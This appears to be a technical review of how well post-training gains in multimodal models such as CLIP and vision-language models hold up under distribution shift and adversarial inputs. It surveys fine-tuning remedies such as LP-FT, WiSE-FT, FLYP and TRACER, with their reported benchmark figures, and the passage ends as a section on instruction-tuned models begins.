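# Out-of-distribution and adversarial robustness of multimodal foundation models: which post-training gains hold up

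## What is post-training, and what does it mean for its gains to hold up?

A multimodal foundation model is a large neural network that works with both images and text. Its developers train it once, at great expense, on a very large and general collection of data, and then adapt it to particular uses. The first stage is called pre-training, and any later training is post-training. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) write that post-training is meant to make the model better at specific tasks and to bring its behaviour closer to what people prefer.

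The usual evidence that post-training worked is a higher test score. Often the test is in-distribution (ID), meaning that its examples come from the same kind of data as the training examples. For example, a model trained on photographs of a hundred kinds of object is tested on new photographs of the same hundred kinds. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test differs from the training data in a way that leaves the task meaningful, such as using pencil drawings instead of photographs. An adversarial input is one that someone chose or altered to make a model err.

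A gain holds up to the extent that it survives such changes. The comparison is with the starting model, which is the model just before the post-training in question. A post-trained model has gained on drawings if it does better on them than the starting model did, and lost if it does worse, however well it does in absolute terms.

### What goes in and what comes out

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Training used 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step, the model received 32,768 pairs and had to pick out the true pairings from more than a billion possible ones.

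CLIP can classify images without further training. In this procedure, called zero-shot classification, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and assigns the image to the class whose caption is closest to it. On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, zero-shot CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

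A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and writes text. It has three parts, which *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) sets out in formulas. An image encoder $E$ turns a picture $x$ into a series of vectors $V = E(x)$, one for each patch. A small connector $P$, also called a projector, adapter or merger, converts these into the format of the language model's word vectors, giving $Z = P(V)$. The language model then processes $Z$ together with the question, handling patches and words in the same way. In Qwen3-VL, for example, the encoder is SigLIP-2, a relative of CLIP; the connector is a two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token; and the language model is Qwen3 (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

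VLMs that use a CLIP-style encoder can inherit CLIP's strengths and weaknesses. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the encoder of the earlier Qwen2.5-VL began with CLIP-style training before its developers trained all three parts together. It therefore matters which parts a round of post-training changes. The experiments in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* train only the connector. Such training cannot recover visual details that the frozen encoder has discarded.

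A unified multimodal model takes in images and text and can produce either. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu et al., 2026) sorts recent models by their inputs and outputs, and lists BAGEL, Show-o2 and Janus-Pro among those that take in and produce both images and text. Many unified models have two image encoders, one for interpreting images and one for producing them. Interpreting an image depends mostly on its high-level meaning, as *What Generation Knows* (2026) explains, and CLIP or SigLIP captures that meaning well. Producing an image requires fine detail, so developers use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a compact code and rebuilds the image from that code.

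Unified models also differ in how they generate images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) separates models that predict an image token by token, like text, from models that use diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. Combining image understanding and generation in one model does not make the two consistent. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (Xie, Darrell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unified model that can often recognise yellow broccoli in a picture, yet draws green broccoli when the prompt specifies yellow.

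### Three ways to train further

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given correct answers. Lu and colleagues define its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as an average over the training examples. A single example contributes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta; x, y) = -\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

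Here $x$ is the prompt, including any picture, and $y$ is the answer that the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ supplies. The answer consists of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, which are words or pieces of words, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to each token after the prompt and the tokens before it. A supplied token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gives it probability 0.9. The loss depends only on the supplied wording, so giving high probability to an equally correct answer in other words does not lower it.

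The same idea applies to CLIP, where the supplied answer is a class label. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) minimise the corresponding loss over class scores. In one version they adjust both the image encoder and a final linear layer, and in the other they adjust only the linear layer.

A reconstruction objective needs no answers from outside, because the image itself is the target. In the method of Xie and colleagues, which they call RecA, the loss is

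$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}(\theta) = \ell\big(f_\theta([\,t\,;\,h_v\,]),\; I\,\big)$$

where $I$ is an image, $h_v$ the vectors that the model's own understanding encoder extracts from it, and $t$ a short instruction such as "Describe the image in detail". The unified model $f_\theta$ must produce the image again from these, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the result and the original. After training, users go back to ordinary text prompts. Any improvement they notice has therefore already crossed a gap, from prompts that consist mostly of image vectors to prompts that consist of words.

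Reward-based training, usually by reinforcement learning (RL), scores answers that the model has generated itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reward $r$ may come from a fixed rule, such as one point for a correct final answer and none otherwise, or from human preferences. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the starting model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Lu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 and use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Neither the SFT loss nor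 the reconstruction loss above includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, though a researcher can add one.

Commercial and open releases usually combine these methods. Qwen Team's post-training starts with SFT on long written reasoning, followed by distillation from a stronger teacher model and then RL. The amount of data can differ greatly between stages. *LoopVL* (2026) used 16.81 billion tokens for SFT and 0.006 billion for RL, a ratio of about 2,800 to 1. Because the two stages of such a pipeline differ in the amount and kind of data as well as in the loss, experiments that train with both losses on the same dataset and from the same starting model are more informative.

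### How test inputs differ from training inputs

*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Fang et al., 2025) divides shifts into visual, textual and joint. Questions about post-training need a slightly finer division, because a model may have learned a way of answering as well as a way of interpreting images.

The most heavily studied shifts change the image, in either style or quality. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, simulated weather and compression artefacts to ordinary photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes such a shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the relation between input and correct answer, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same, as when a photograph of a lemon is blurred but its correct label is still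 "lemon". *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) also distinguishes natural shifts, which use unmodified images from a different source, from synthetic shifts, which researchers create by processing existing images.

The wording of the question can change while the picture stays the same. Oh and colleagues produced such shifts by translating English questions into German, Hindi, Arabic and other languages. They tested four VLMs from the LLaVA family. Performance fell further as the shift grew more severe, and it fell more when pictures and questions both changed than when only one did.

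New rules or a new answer format pose a different difficulty, because the response that training reinforced is no longer the right one for the same picture. Suppose a model has learned to report an object's position in pixels, but the test requires percentages of the image's width. If the model keeps answering in pixels, it fails every item, even if it locates the object perfectly. The same thing happens when the scoring of a visual puzzle changes but its pieces stay the same.

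Last, the task may be new. A model trained to name objects may have to count them, or one trained to pick out small details may have to answer general questions. *VAD* (2026), which proposes a distillation method for fine-grained perception, tests its trained models on four broader benchmarks that were not used in the training. A gain on a new task is strong evidence of a general skill. No change can also be a good result if the concern was that specialised training would weaken the model's other abilities.

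### Inputs built to cause errors

An attacker designs adversarial inputs to make the model fail, whereas nobody drew the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch to defeat a classifier. The attacker can change different parts of the input.

People may write questions meant to make the model fail, such as asking for the colour of a dog's collar when the dog in the picture isn't wearing one. The picture and the question are both ordinary, but the question can fool a model that tends to answer from habit. Another approach adds misleading context to a fair question, such as a false hint in the prompt, a wrong caption, or a line of text inside the picture. The third approach changes only the picture. It uses an optimiser, a program that searches for the pixel changes most harmful to the model's answer, within a stated limit that usually keeps them hard to notice.

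An adversarial test can also be built by selecting images that a model gets wrong. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among stronger ones each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Scores on such a test therefore partly reflect how much better a model is than the one used to build it. The same may well become true of questions that people write to fool this year's VLMs.

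Success on one of these kinds of input implies little about success on the others. The largest body of evidence comes from Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They asked whether models that did better on corrupted images than their ordinary accuracy would predict also did better than predicted on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to imitate the original test set. The correlation was weak, at 0.24. Between pixel attacks and ImageNetV2, it was close to zero, at −0.05.

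Those were image classifiers with no language model attached, and a VLM can fail in more places. Small pixel changes exploit the sensitivity of the image encoder. A drawing lacks the texture that an encoder may depend on. A false hint in the text prompt leaves the encoder's output unchanged but gives the language model information that conflicts with it. There is no particular reason to expect training that strengthens the model at one of these points to help at another.

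### How to judge a gain

The ID change is the post-trained model's ID score minus the starting model's, and the OOD change is the same difference on the shifted test. Taori and colleagues call the OOD change relative robustness.

When an effect is large, these two numbers are enough to show whether a gain holds up. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on images that the model had failed to classify in eight attempts. Its accuracy rose from 78.26% to 85.34% on ImageNet but fell from 57.32% to 43.25% on the renditions in ImageNet-R, so the gain did not hold up.

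Matters are less plain when both scores rise. Better classifiers are generally better everywhere, so part of any OOD improvement is what one would expect from the ID improvement alone. *Effective robustness*, which Taori and colleagues introduced, removes this part:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty weight in the RL loss) gives the OOD accuracy typical of ordinary models with a given ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated it by fitting a line to 78 classifiers that had received no special treatment for robustness, after rescaling the axes to make the relationship linear. On ImageNetV2 the fit was almost perfect.

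The measures can diverge. In an example with invented numbers, the fitted line is 1.2 × ID accuracy − 30, with everything in percentage points.

| Invented example | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy on the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70 | 62 | 54 | +8 |
| After post-training | 80 | 65 | 66 | −1 |
| Change | +10 | +3 | +12 | −9 |

Post-training has raised ID accuracy by ten points and OOD accuracy by three, so the new model is better for anyone who needs correct answers on the shifted data. But an ordinary model that gained ten points on ID data would have gained twelve on the shifted data. The model has moved from well above the trend line for ordinary models to just below it. It has lost its unusual robustness, which is hard to see from the higher ID accuracy.

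The opposite mistake is also possible, because effective robustness can rise while both accuracies fall. Taori and colleagues observed something close to this in classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks. On a test of near-identical video frames, these models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than they were without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore call an intervention useful only if it produces positive effective robustness and also raises accuracy on the shifted data.

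Measuring effective robustness also requires a population of comparable models to fit the line to, and Taori and colleagues warn that other shifts may follow different trends. An experiment on one or two VLMs has no such population, so Lu and colleagues report only the two accuracies. VLMs also need another control, because some questions can be answered from their wording alone. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* pairs each test with a blind run, which gives the same model the same text without the image, and reports the difference between the two results.

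### Traps in measurement

The most familiar source of false gains is training on the test. Xie and colleagues found that BLIP3o-60k, a popular training set of images from OpenAI's GPT-4o, contains 7,000 image-text pairs whose captions nearly duplicate the prompt templates of GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether generated pictures contain the right objects, colours and positions. SFT on the full set gave a GenEval score of 84.95. Without the 7,000 pairs, the score was 80.88, while the score on DPGBench, a benchmark with long and detailed prompts, changed by only 0.05. When their own method, RecA, was trained on the same data, removing the pairs lowered its GenEval score by just 0.45. Xie and colleagues have an interest in that contrast, but the SFT result is hard to explain except by leakage. Leakage is also relevant to RecA's best GenEval score, 0.90 on a scale of 0 to 1, which comes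 from training that included GPT-4o images. Without those images, the score is 0.86.

Apparent gains can also come from chance, because image generators start from random noise and training runs vary with the random seed. Xie and colleagues averaged twelve seeds for some models, including the Harmon and BAGEL baselines, and elsewhere used a single seed unless they state otherwise. Chance hardly matters for Harmon's rise of 12.8 points on GenEval. But without repeated runs, we can't tell whether BAGEL's rise from 0.50 to 0.52 on WISE, a test of world knowledge in image generation, is real. The average gains of 0.24 and 0.23 points that *VAD* reports on its four broader benchmarks call for the same caution. They are better evidence that the training did no harm than that it improved the model.

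A subtler problem arises when researchers use the OOD test to choose among checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different moments or settings of training. They may be tempted to do this because ID accuracy is not always a sufficient guide. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in the settings for fine-tuning CLIP substantially altered its robustness, and that ID accuracy alone was not enough to identify the best settings. But choosing the checkpoint with the best OOD score makes the test part of the training procedure, and the reported score, as the highest of several, partly reflects luck. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the final benchmarks out of both training and selection, as *VAD* does with its four.

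A benchmark labelled "OOD" may not be out of distribution for every model. ImageNet-C was a fair test of classifiers trained on clean photographs, but Li and colleagues point out that web-scale datasets are full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images. They built LAION-C to replace it, using distortions so artificial that they should be rare online, such as a photograph rebuilt as a mosaic of smaller photographs.

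Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such overlap in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They trained one CLIP model on 57 million web images, filtered by a classifier to exclude drawings, paintings and other renditions, and another on an ordinary web sample of the same size. The two models scored similarly on natural photographs (36.88% and 37.62%), but on renditions the filtered model scored 21.98% and the ordinary one 40.66%. Nearly half of the ordinary model's apparent generalisation to a new style therefore came from having that style in its training data.

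For many current models the pre-training data are not public, so nobody outside the developer can say with confidence which images are new to them. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the terms ID and OOD for a related reason. A zero-shot CLIP model has not been trained on ImageNet's own examples, so even "in-distribution" is inexact for the starting model. Researchers can usually establish whether a test is OOD in the narrower sense that it differs from the post-training data. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026), for example, adds a test from a dataset that appears in neither its training data nor its main evaluation. Such a test may still resemble the pre-training data. If a model does worse on drawings after fine-tuning on photographs, it may have lost something it learned from drawings in pre-training, or it may have failed to extend its knowledge to something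 new. The OOD score alone cannot distinguish these two explanations.

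## Why does fine-tuning CLIP raise one score and lower others?

The problem became known when Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP. They fitted a linear classifier to the output of its frozen image encoder, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they estimated was about three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy on seven test sets with distribution shifts fell slightly. They did not know why, or whether training the whole encoder would have the same effect.

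Wortsman and colleagues addressed the second question using five test sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still uses four of them as its natural shifts: ImageNet-V2 (new photographs), ImageNet-R (renditions), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) and ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong). The fifth, ObjectNet, shows objects in varied scenes and positions. The table below gives the results for a large CLIP model, in per cent. Its last row is for a remedy discussed later, which averages the original and fine-tuned weights.

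| | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Only the linear classifier trained | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Whole encoder trained | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Weights averaged half and half | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

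Training the whole encoder raised the ImageNet score by one point over training the classifier alone, but lowered scores on the shifted sets by another four. The only shifted set where fine-tuning helped was ImageNet-V2, the one most like the training data.

The ImageNet score is a poor indicator of accuracy under distribution shift. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model at two learning rates that differed tenfold, the results differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift.

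### A mismatch between the encoder and the output layer

The best-known explanation comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They analysed a simplified network whose prediction is $v^\top B x$. Here $x$ is the input, $B$ is the pre-trained encoder, which turns $x$ into features, and $v$ is a new output layer, or head. If the prediction for a training example misses the right answer by $e$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the encoder is

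$$\nabla_B\, e^2 = 2e\, v\, x^\top$$

The encoder changes only in directions that occur in the training inputs, because the update is a multiple of $x^\top$. It changes more when the error is large, for example when the head starts from random weights. Gradient descent then reduces the error by adjusting the head and encoder together, even if the encoder was already correct. The head ends up fitted to the changed features and fits the unchanged ones poorly.

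In a small invented example, the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and the encoder already computes the feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the ideal head is $v = 1$. The head starts at 0, and every training input has $x_2 = 0$, so $b_2$ stays at 1. Training stops once $v b_1 = 1$, which with small steps happens at $v = 0.79$ and $b_1 = 1.27$. The model then makes no errors on the training data, but it predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the input $(0, 1)$.

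Suppose instead that we first freeze the encoder and train only the head, which is called linear probing. Here it gives $v = 1$, which is correct in both directions. The error is then zero, so full fine-tuning afterward doesn't change the weights. Kumar and colleagues call this two-stage procedure LP-FT. Real encoders are imperfect, so the second stage still has some error to reduce, but it starts from a much smaller one.

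They tested the idea on ten distribution shifts, using CLIP and other pre-trained encoders:

| | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The theory also predicts that early stopping will not fix full fine-tuning, because the mismatch lasts throughout training. Kumar and colleagues tested this by choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the OOD test data, which favours fine-tuning as much as possible. Fine-tuning scored 61.3% on that data, against 67.1% for linear probing.

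Direct measurements of the features match the theory less closely. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved more, as predicted, but in the simplified network the unfamiliar directions should not move at all. LP-FT moved both sets of features less than a tenth as far as fine-tuning did.

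Preserving pre-trained features helps only if the features are good and the test images are unfamiliar. When Kumar and colleagues began with a weaker encoder, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the shifted data, 71% to 66%. Full fine-tuning also won, 92.3% to 82.7%, on a test set that closely matched the training distribution.

### What else fine-tuning changes

A random starting head can't fully explain the loss, because Wortsman and colleagues did not use one. They started with CLIP's zero-shot classifier, made from the text encoder's vectors for the class captions, and still lost 4.8 points under shift. *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared three starting heads on a mid-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16. After fine-tuning, all three scored between 81.0% and 81.7% on ImageNet. Under shift they averaged 45.1% with a random head, 48.7% with the text-based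 head and 54.0% with a linear-probed one, compared with 53.5% for the zero-shot model. The text-based head is right on only 68.3% of ImageNet at the start, so gradient descent still has plenty of error to pass on to the encoder. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' account but doesn't prove it.

Mao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning lowers these scores by erasing information about context. They asked CLIP to classify pictures as photographs, cartoons, sketches or paintings by comparing them with captions. Its accuracy was 82.5% before fine-tuning on object labels and 26.7% afterwards, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their remedy, CAR-FT, penalizes the model when its probabilities for these contexts move away from the original model's. With CAR-FT, context recognition was 83.5%, and average accuracy under distribution shift was 56.9%. However, the captions' vectors stay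 fixed while fine-tuning changes the image encoder, so the 26.7% score may mean that the information is still present but no longer lines up with the captions.

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, studied how fine-tuning moves CLIP's image vectors. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the original CLIP. The autoencoder is a network that approximates each image vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features, such as "ladder" or "red paint". After ordinary fine-tuning, only 19% of the active features were the same as before, and the dictionary approximated the new vectors less accurately than a vector of zeros would have.

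The simplest method tested for limiting how far the features move during fine-tuning adds $\lambda\lVert r - r_0 \rVert^2$ to the loss, where $r$ is the encoder's output for an image and $r_0$ is the original encoder's output for the same image. Accuracy on ImageNet was 82.8%, against 81.3% for plain fine-tuning, and the average on four shifted sets was 64.5%, against 59.1%. SAE-FT, a more elaborate penalty that discourages features that were inactive in the original model, averaged 64.6% on the shifted sets. The plain fine-tuning figures come from an earlier paper, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Still, whatever causes the features to move, keeping them near their original values removes most of the damage, and it matters little which features the penalty targets.

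### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues' remedy, WiSE-FT, leaves training as it is and changes the finished model. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives zero-shot CLIP, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model. In the first table above, the model at $\alpha = 0.5$ is more accurate than either of them, both on ImageNet and on the average of the shifts.

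Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and seems to stay in a region where accuracy remains high all along the straight line between the two. Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually gives a useless model. It is less clear why the averaged model should be better than both of the models it came from. When only the linear classifier has changed, averaging weights amounts to averaging outputs, and Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model tended to be more confident on ImageNet and the original model under distribution shift, which is where each was more accurate. They leave open why averaging helps when the whole encoder is fine-tuned.

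Mao and colleagues reported an exception. When they averaged their CAR-FT model with zero-shot CLIP, ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.1%, while average accuracy under distribution shift rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. The same pattern appeared with five other CLIP encoders. They suggest that CAR-FT had already retained what was useful in the original model, so mixing in a less accurate model only reduced the gain on ImageNet.

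Part of the disagreement is about how to choose $\alpha$. Setting it to 1 returns the fine-tuned model unchanged, so choosing $\alpha$ for ImageNet accuracy should sacrifice almost none of that accuracy. Mao and colleagues describe their $\alpha$ as optimal, but it must have favoured the shifted test sets. Their result does show that averaging involves a trade-off when the fine-tuning already protects the original features.

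The second exception, iWildCam, matters more in practice. It is a set of wildlife photographs in which the test images come from different cameras than the training images. Wortsman and colleagues reported that half-and-half averaging improved OOD performance on it by 6.2 points. With a smaller CLIP model, Morelli and colleagues found that the same averaging lowered OOD performance from 35.6 to 30.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, and even the best $\alpha$ gave only 33.1. Zero-shot CLIP scores 11.0 on this task, so there is little in the original weights worth restoring. The simple penalty on feature movement did not help either and gave a score of 34.7.

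### Training with the original loss, or training fewer weights

In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP without a separate output layer. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption, as in zero-shot classification, and trains both encoders to match images to captions with the contrastive loss used in CLIP's pre-training. FLYP scored 82.6% on ImageNet and 60.2% on the five ImageNet shifts, compared with 81.4% and 54.8% for standard fine-tuning. LP-FT did about as well under shift, at 60.5%. Averaging FLYP's weights with the original ones raised both scores, to 82.9% and 63.2%.

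The reason for FLYP's success is uncertain. Performance fell when Goyal and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the ordinary classification loss, though they kept the captions and still trained both encoders. It also fell when they froze the text encoder. The contrastive loss has an apparent flaw. If two images in a batch show the same class, it pushes each away from the other's caption, although that caption is correct. When they corrected this, accuracy on a two-class medical dataset fell by 1.3 points. Matching the pre-training procedure exactly seems to help, but they had no theory of why.

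In *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) froze CLIP and inserted small linear modules, called adapters, into each layer of both encoders. An adapter takes a layer's output $X$ and returns $X + XW$, where only $W$ is trained. Their method, R-Adapter, randomly switches adapters off during training, keeps a running average of $W$, and finally multiplies $W$ by a factor $\alpha$, usually 0.5. Because the adapters are linear, they can then be merged into the frozen layers, so the finished model is no slower than the original. Scaling $W$ by $\alpha$ is another form of weight averaging, since shrinking $W$ moves the layer part of the way back to its original weights.

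When Kim and colleagues tested the components separately, scaling back the adapters produced most of the improvement. It raised their basic version's score by 5.8 points, while random switching added 1.9. On ViT-B/16, the full method trained 20.5 million weights instead of 86.7 million and scored 82.0% on ImageNet and 64.8% under shift. On a smaller CLIP model, two existing adapter methods averaged 48.5% and 48.3% under shift, slightly below zero-shot CLIP's 48.7%. Freezing most of a model is therefore not enough to protect it, because a small set of new weights can still alter its features considerably.

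### TRACER and persistent regularisation

Penalties such as CAR-FT's always use the original model as their reference. In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed reference limits how well the model learns the new task, while the usual moving reference stops having any effect. Their method uses distillation, in which a model in training (the student) also learns to match the outputs of a second model (the teacher).

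They begin with a linear version of CLIP whose text encoder stays frozen. $W_0$ is the original image encoder, $W^\star$ the smallest solution that fits the new task, and $P$ the projection onto the directions that occur in the training images. Plain fine-tuning and distillation from a fixed copy of the original model end at

$$W_{\mathrm{plain}} = W_0(I-P) + W^\star \qquad W_{\mathrm{fixed}} = W_0(I-P) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,W_0P + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,W^\star$$

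where $\lambda$ is the strength of distillation. Both leave the directions outside the training data alone. Within those directions, plain fine-tuning replaces the old solution, and the fixed teacher mixes old and new. With $\lambda = 1$ the mixture is half and half, so the student never fully learns the task.

A common alternative is a teacher that follows the student as an exponential moving average (EMA), in which recent versions count most. As training settles down, such a teacher becomes almost identical to the student, and matching it no longer restrains anything. TRACER's teacher $\psi_t$ averages the student's whole history instead:

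$$\psi_t = (1-\omega_t)\,\psi_{t-1} + \omega_t\,\theta_t, \qquad \omega_t = \frac{\kappa(\tau_t)}{\sum_{j\le t}\kappa(\tau_j)}, \qquad \kappa(\tau) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the student at step $t$, and $\tau$ is the fraction of training completed. The weighting $\kappa$ is U-shaped, so by the end, the first and last tenths of training each supply about 20% of the teacher. The teacher therefore adapts to the task while keeping a substantial share of the early model, which Asadollahzadeh and colleagues call persistent regularisation. The student minimises a contrastive loss like FLYP's plus a four-part distillation loss that compares the two models' image and text vectors and the similarities between them.

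A theorem shows that, within the training directions, TRACER's student eventually reaches $W^\star$ without the bias a fixed teacher would introduce. In the linear model, plain fine-tuning also reaches $W^\star$ in those directions, so the theorem explains why TRACER can learn the new task fully but not why it should do better than plain fine-tuning on unfamiliar images. That advantage must come from stopping after a finite time or from the non-linear behaviour of real networks.

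The evidence for this comes from a small experiment in which Asadollahzadeh and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits and then fine-tuned it on a task that it could solve by colour alone. Plain fine-tuning lowered digit accuracy from 96.8% to 59.0%. A fixed teacher limited the drop to 1.8% and a moving-average teacher to 0.1%, so most of the benefit came from having either kind of teacher.

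With ViT-B/16, TRACER scored 82.76% on ImageNet and averaged 64.07% over the five shifts. CaRot, an earlier method with an EMA teacher, scored 83.15% and 62.54%, and FLYP scored 82.72% and 59.45%. TRACER's largest lead over CaRot, 3.4 points, was on ImageNet-A. With a larger encoder, TRACER was again less accurate than CaRot on ImageNet (86.27% against 86.95%) but had a better average under shift (75.32% against 74.13%). With a ResNet-50 encoder, the two methods had nearly the same average under shift, at 42.73% and 42.71%.

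Measurements during training support the proposed mechanism. The gap between student and teacher shrank steadily with an EMA teacher and stayed larger with TRACER's. TRACER's accuracy under distribution shift was almost the same whether its teacher was updated at every step or every 2,500 steps, whereas CaRot's teacher converged to the student when updated at every step. An epoch of TRACER took about 22 minutes, compared with 16 for plain fine-tuning and 29 for CaRot.

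It is harder to establish how much of the improvement comes from the U-shaped average. On four shifted sets, TRACER averaged 65.46% and the fixed teacher 59.55%, a difference that Asadollahzadeh and colleagues attribute to the better teacher. But FLYP, which uses no teacher, reached 60.61% on the same sets, so the fixed-teacher baseline was evidently weak. TRACER's 1.4-point lead over CaRot is a more cautious estimate.

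### How the methods compare

TRACER's tables omit WiSE-FT and R-Adapter, but most of these papers report ViT-B/16 results on the same four test sets (ImageNet-V2, R, Sketch and A). The averages of the published figures below exclude ObjectNet because papers score it differently.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifts | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | Morelli and colleagues |
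| Plain fine-tuning, lowest report | 81.7 | 48.1 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Plain fine-tuning, highest report | 81.3 | 59.1 | Morelli and colleagues |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 60.9 | Kim and colleagues |
| CAR-FT | 83.3 | 63.0 | Mao and colleagues |
| FLYP with weight averaging | 82.9 | 63.7 | Kim and colleagues |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 81.7 | 64.4 | Kim and colleagues |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | Morelli and colleagues |
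| TRACER | 82.8 | 65.5 | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues |
| R-Adapter | 82.0 | 66.0 | Kim and colleagues |

The methods of 2026 mostly improve on older ones in ImageNet score, with similar robustness to distribution shift. R-Adapter, from 2024, scores half a point higher than TRACER under shift and 0.8 points lower on ImageNet. WiSE-FT, which takes a few lines of code, is within two points of both. This robustness does not extend to deliberate attacks on the pixels. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), zero-shot CLIP, WiSE-FT and FLYP all score practically zero under such attacks.

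Reported results for plain fine-tuning vary more than those for the remedies. The averages differ by 11 points for the same CLIP model with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, presumably because of different heads and learning rates. A large improvement over "standard fine-tuning" may therefore reflect the baseline as much as the new method. Compared with zero-shot CLIP, which is a steadier baseline, TRACER gains 14.4 points on ImageNet and 12.2 on ImageNet-V2, but only 5.4 on sketches, 4.8 on ImageNet-A and 1.6 on renditions.

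## How do instruction-tuned models cope with unfamiliar images and questions?

Unlike CLIP, a VLM answers questions in words. Developers train it to do this through SFT on images paired with instructions and written answers, a stage called visual instruction tuning.

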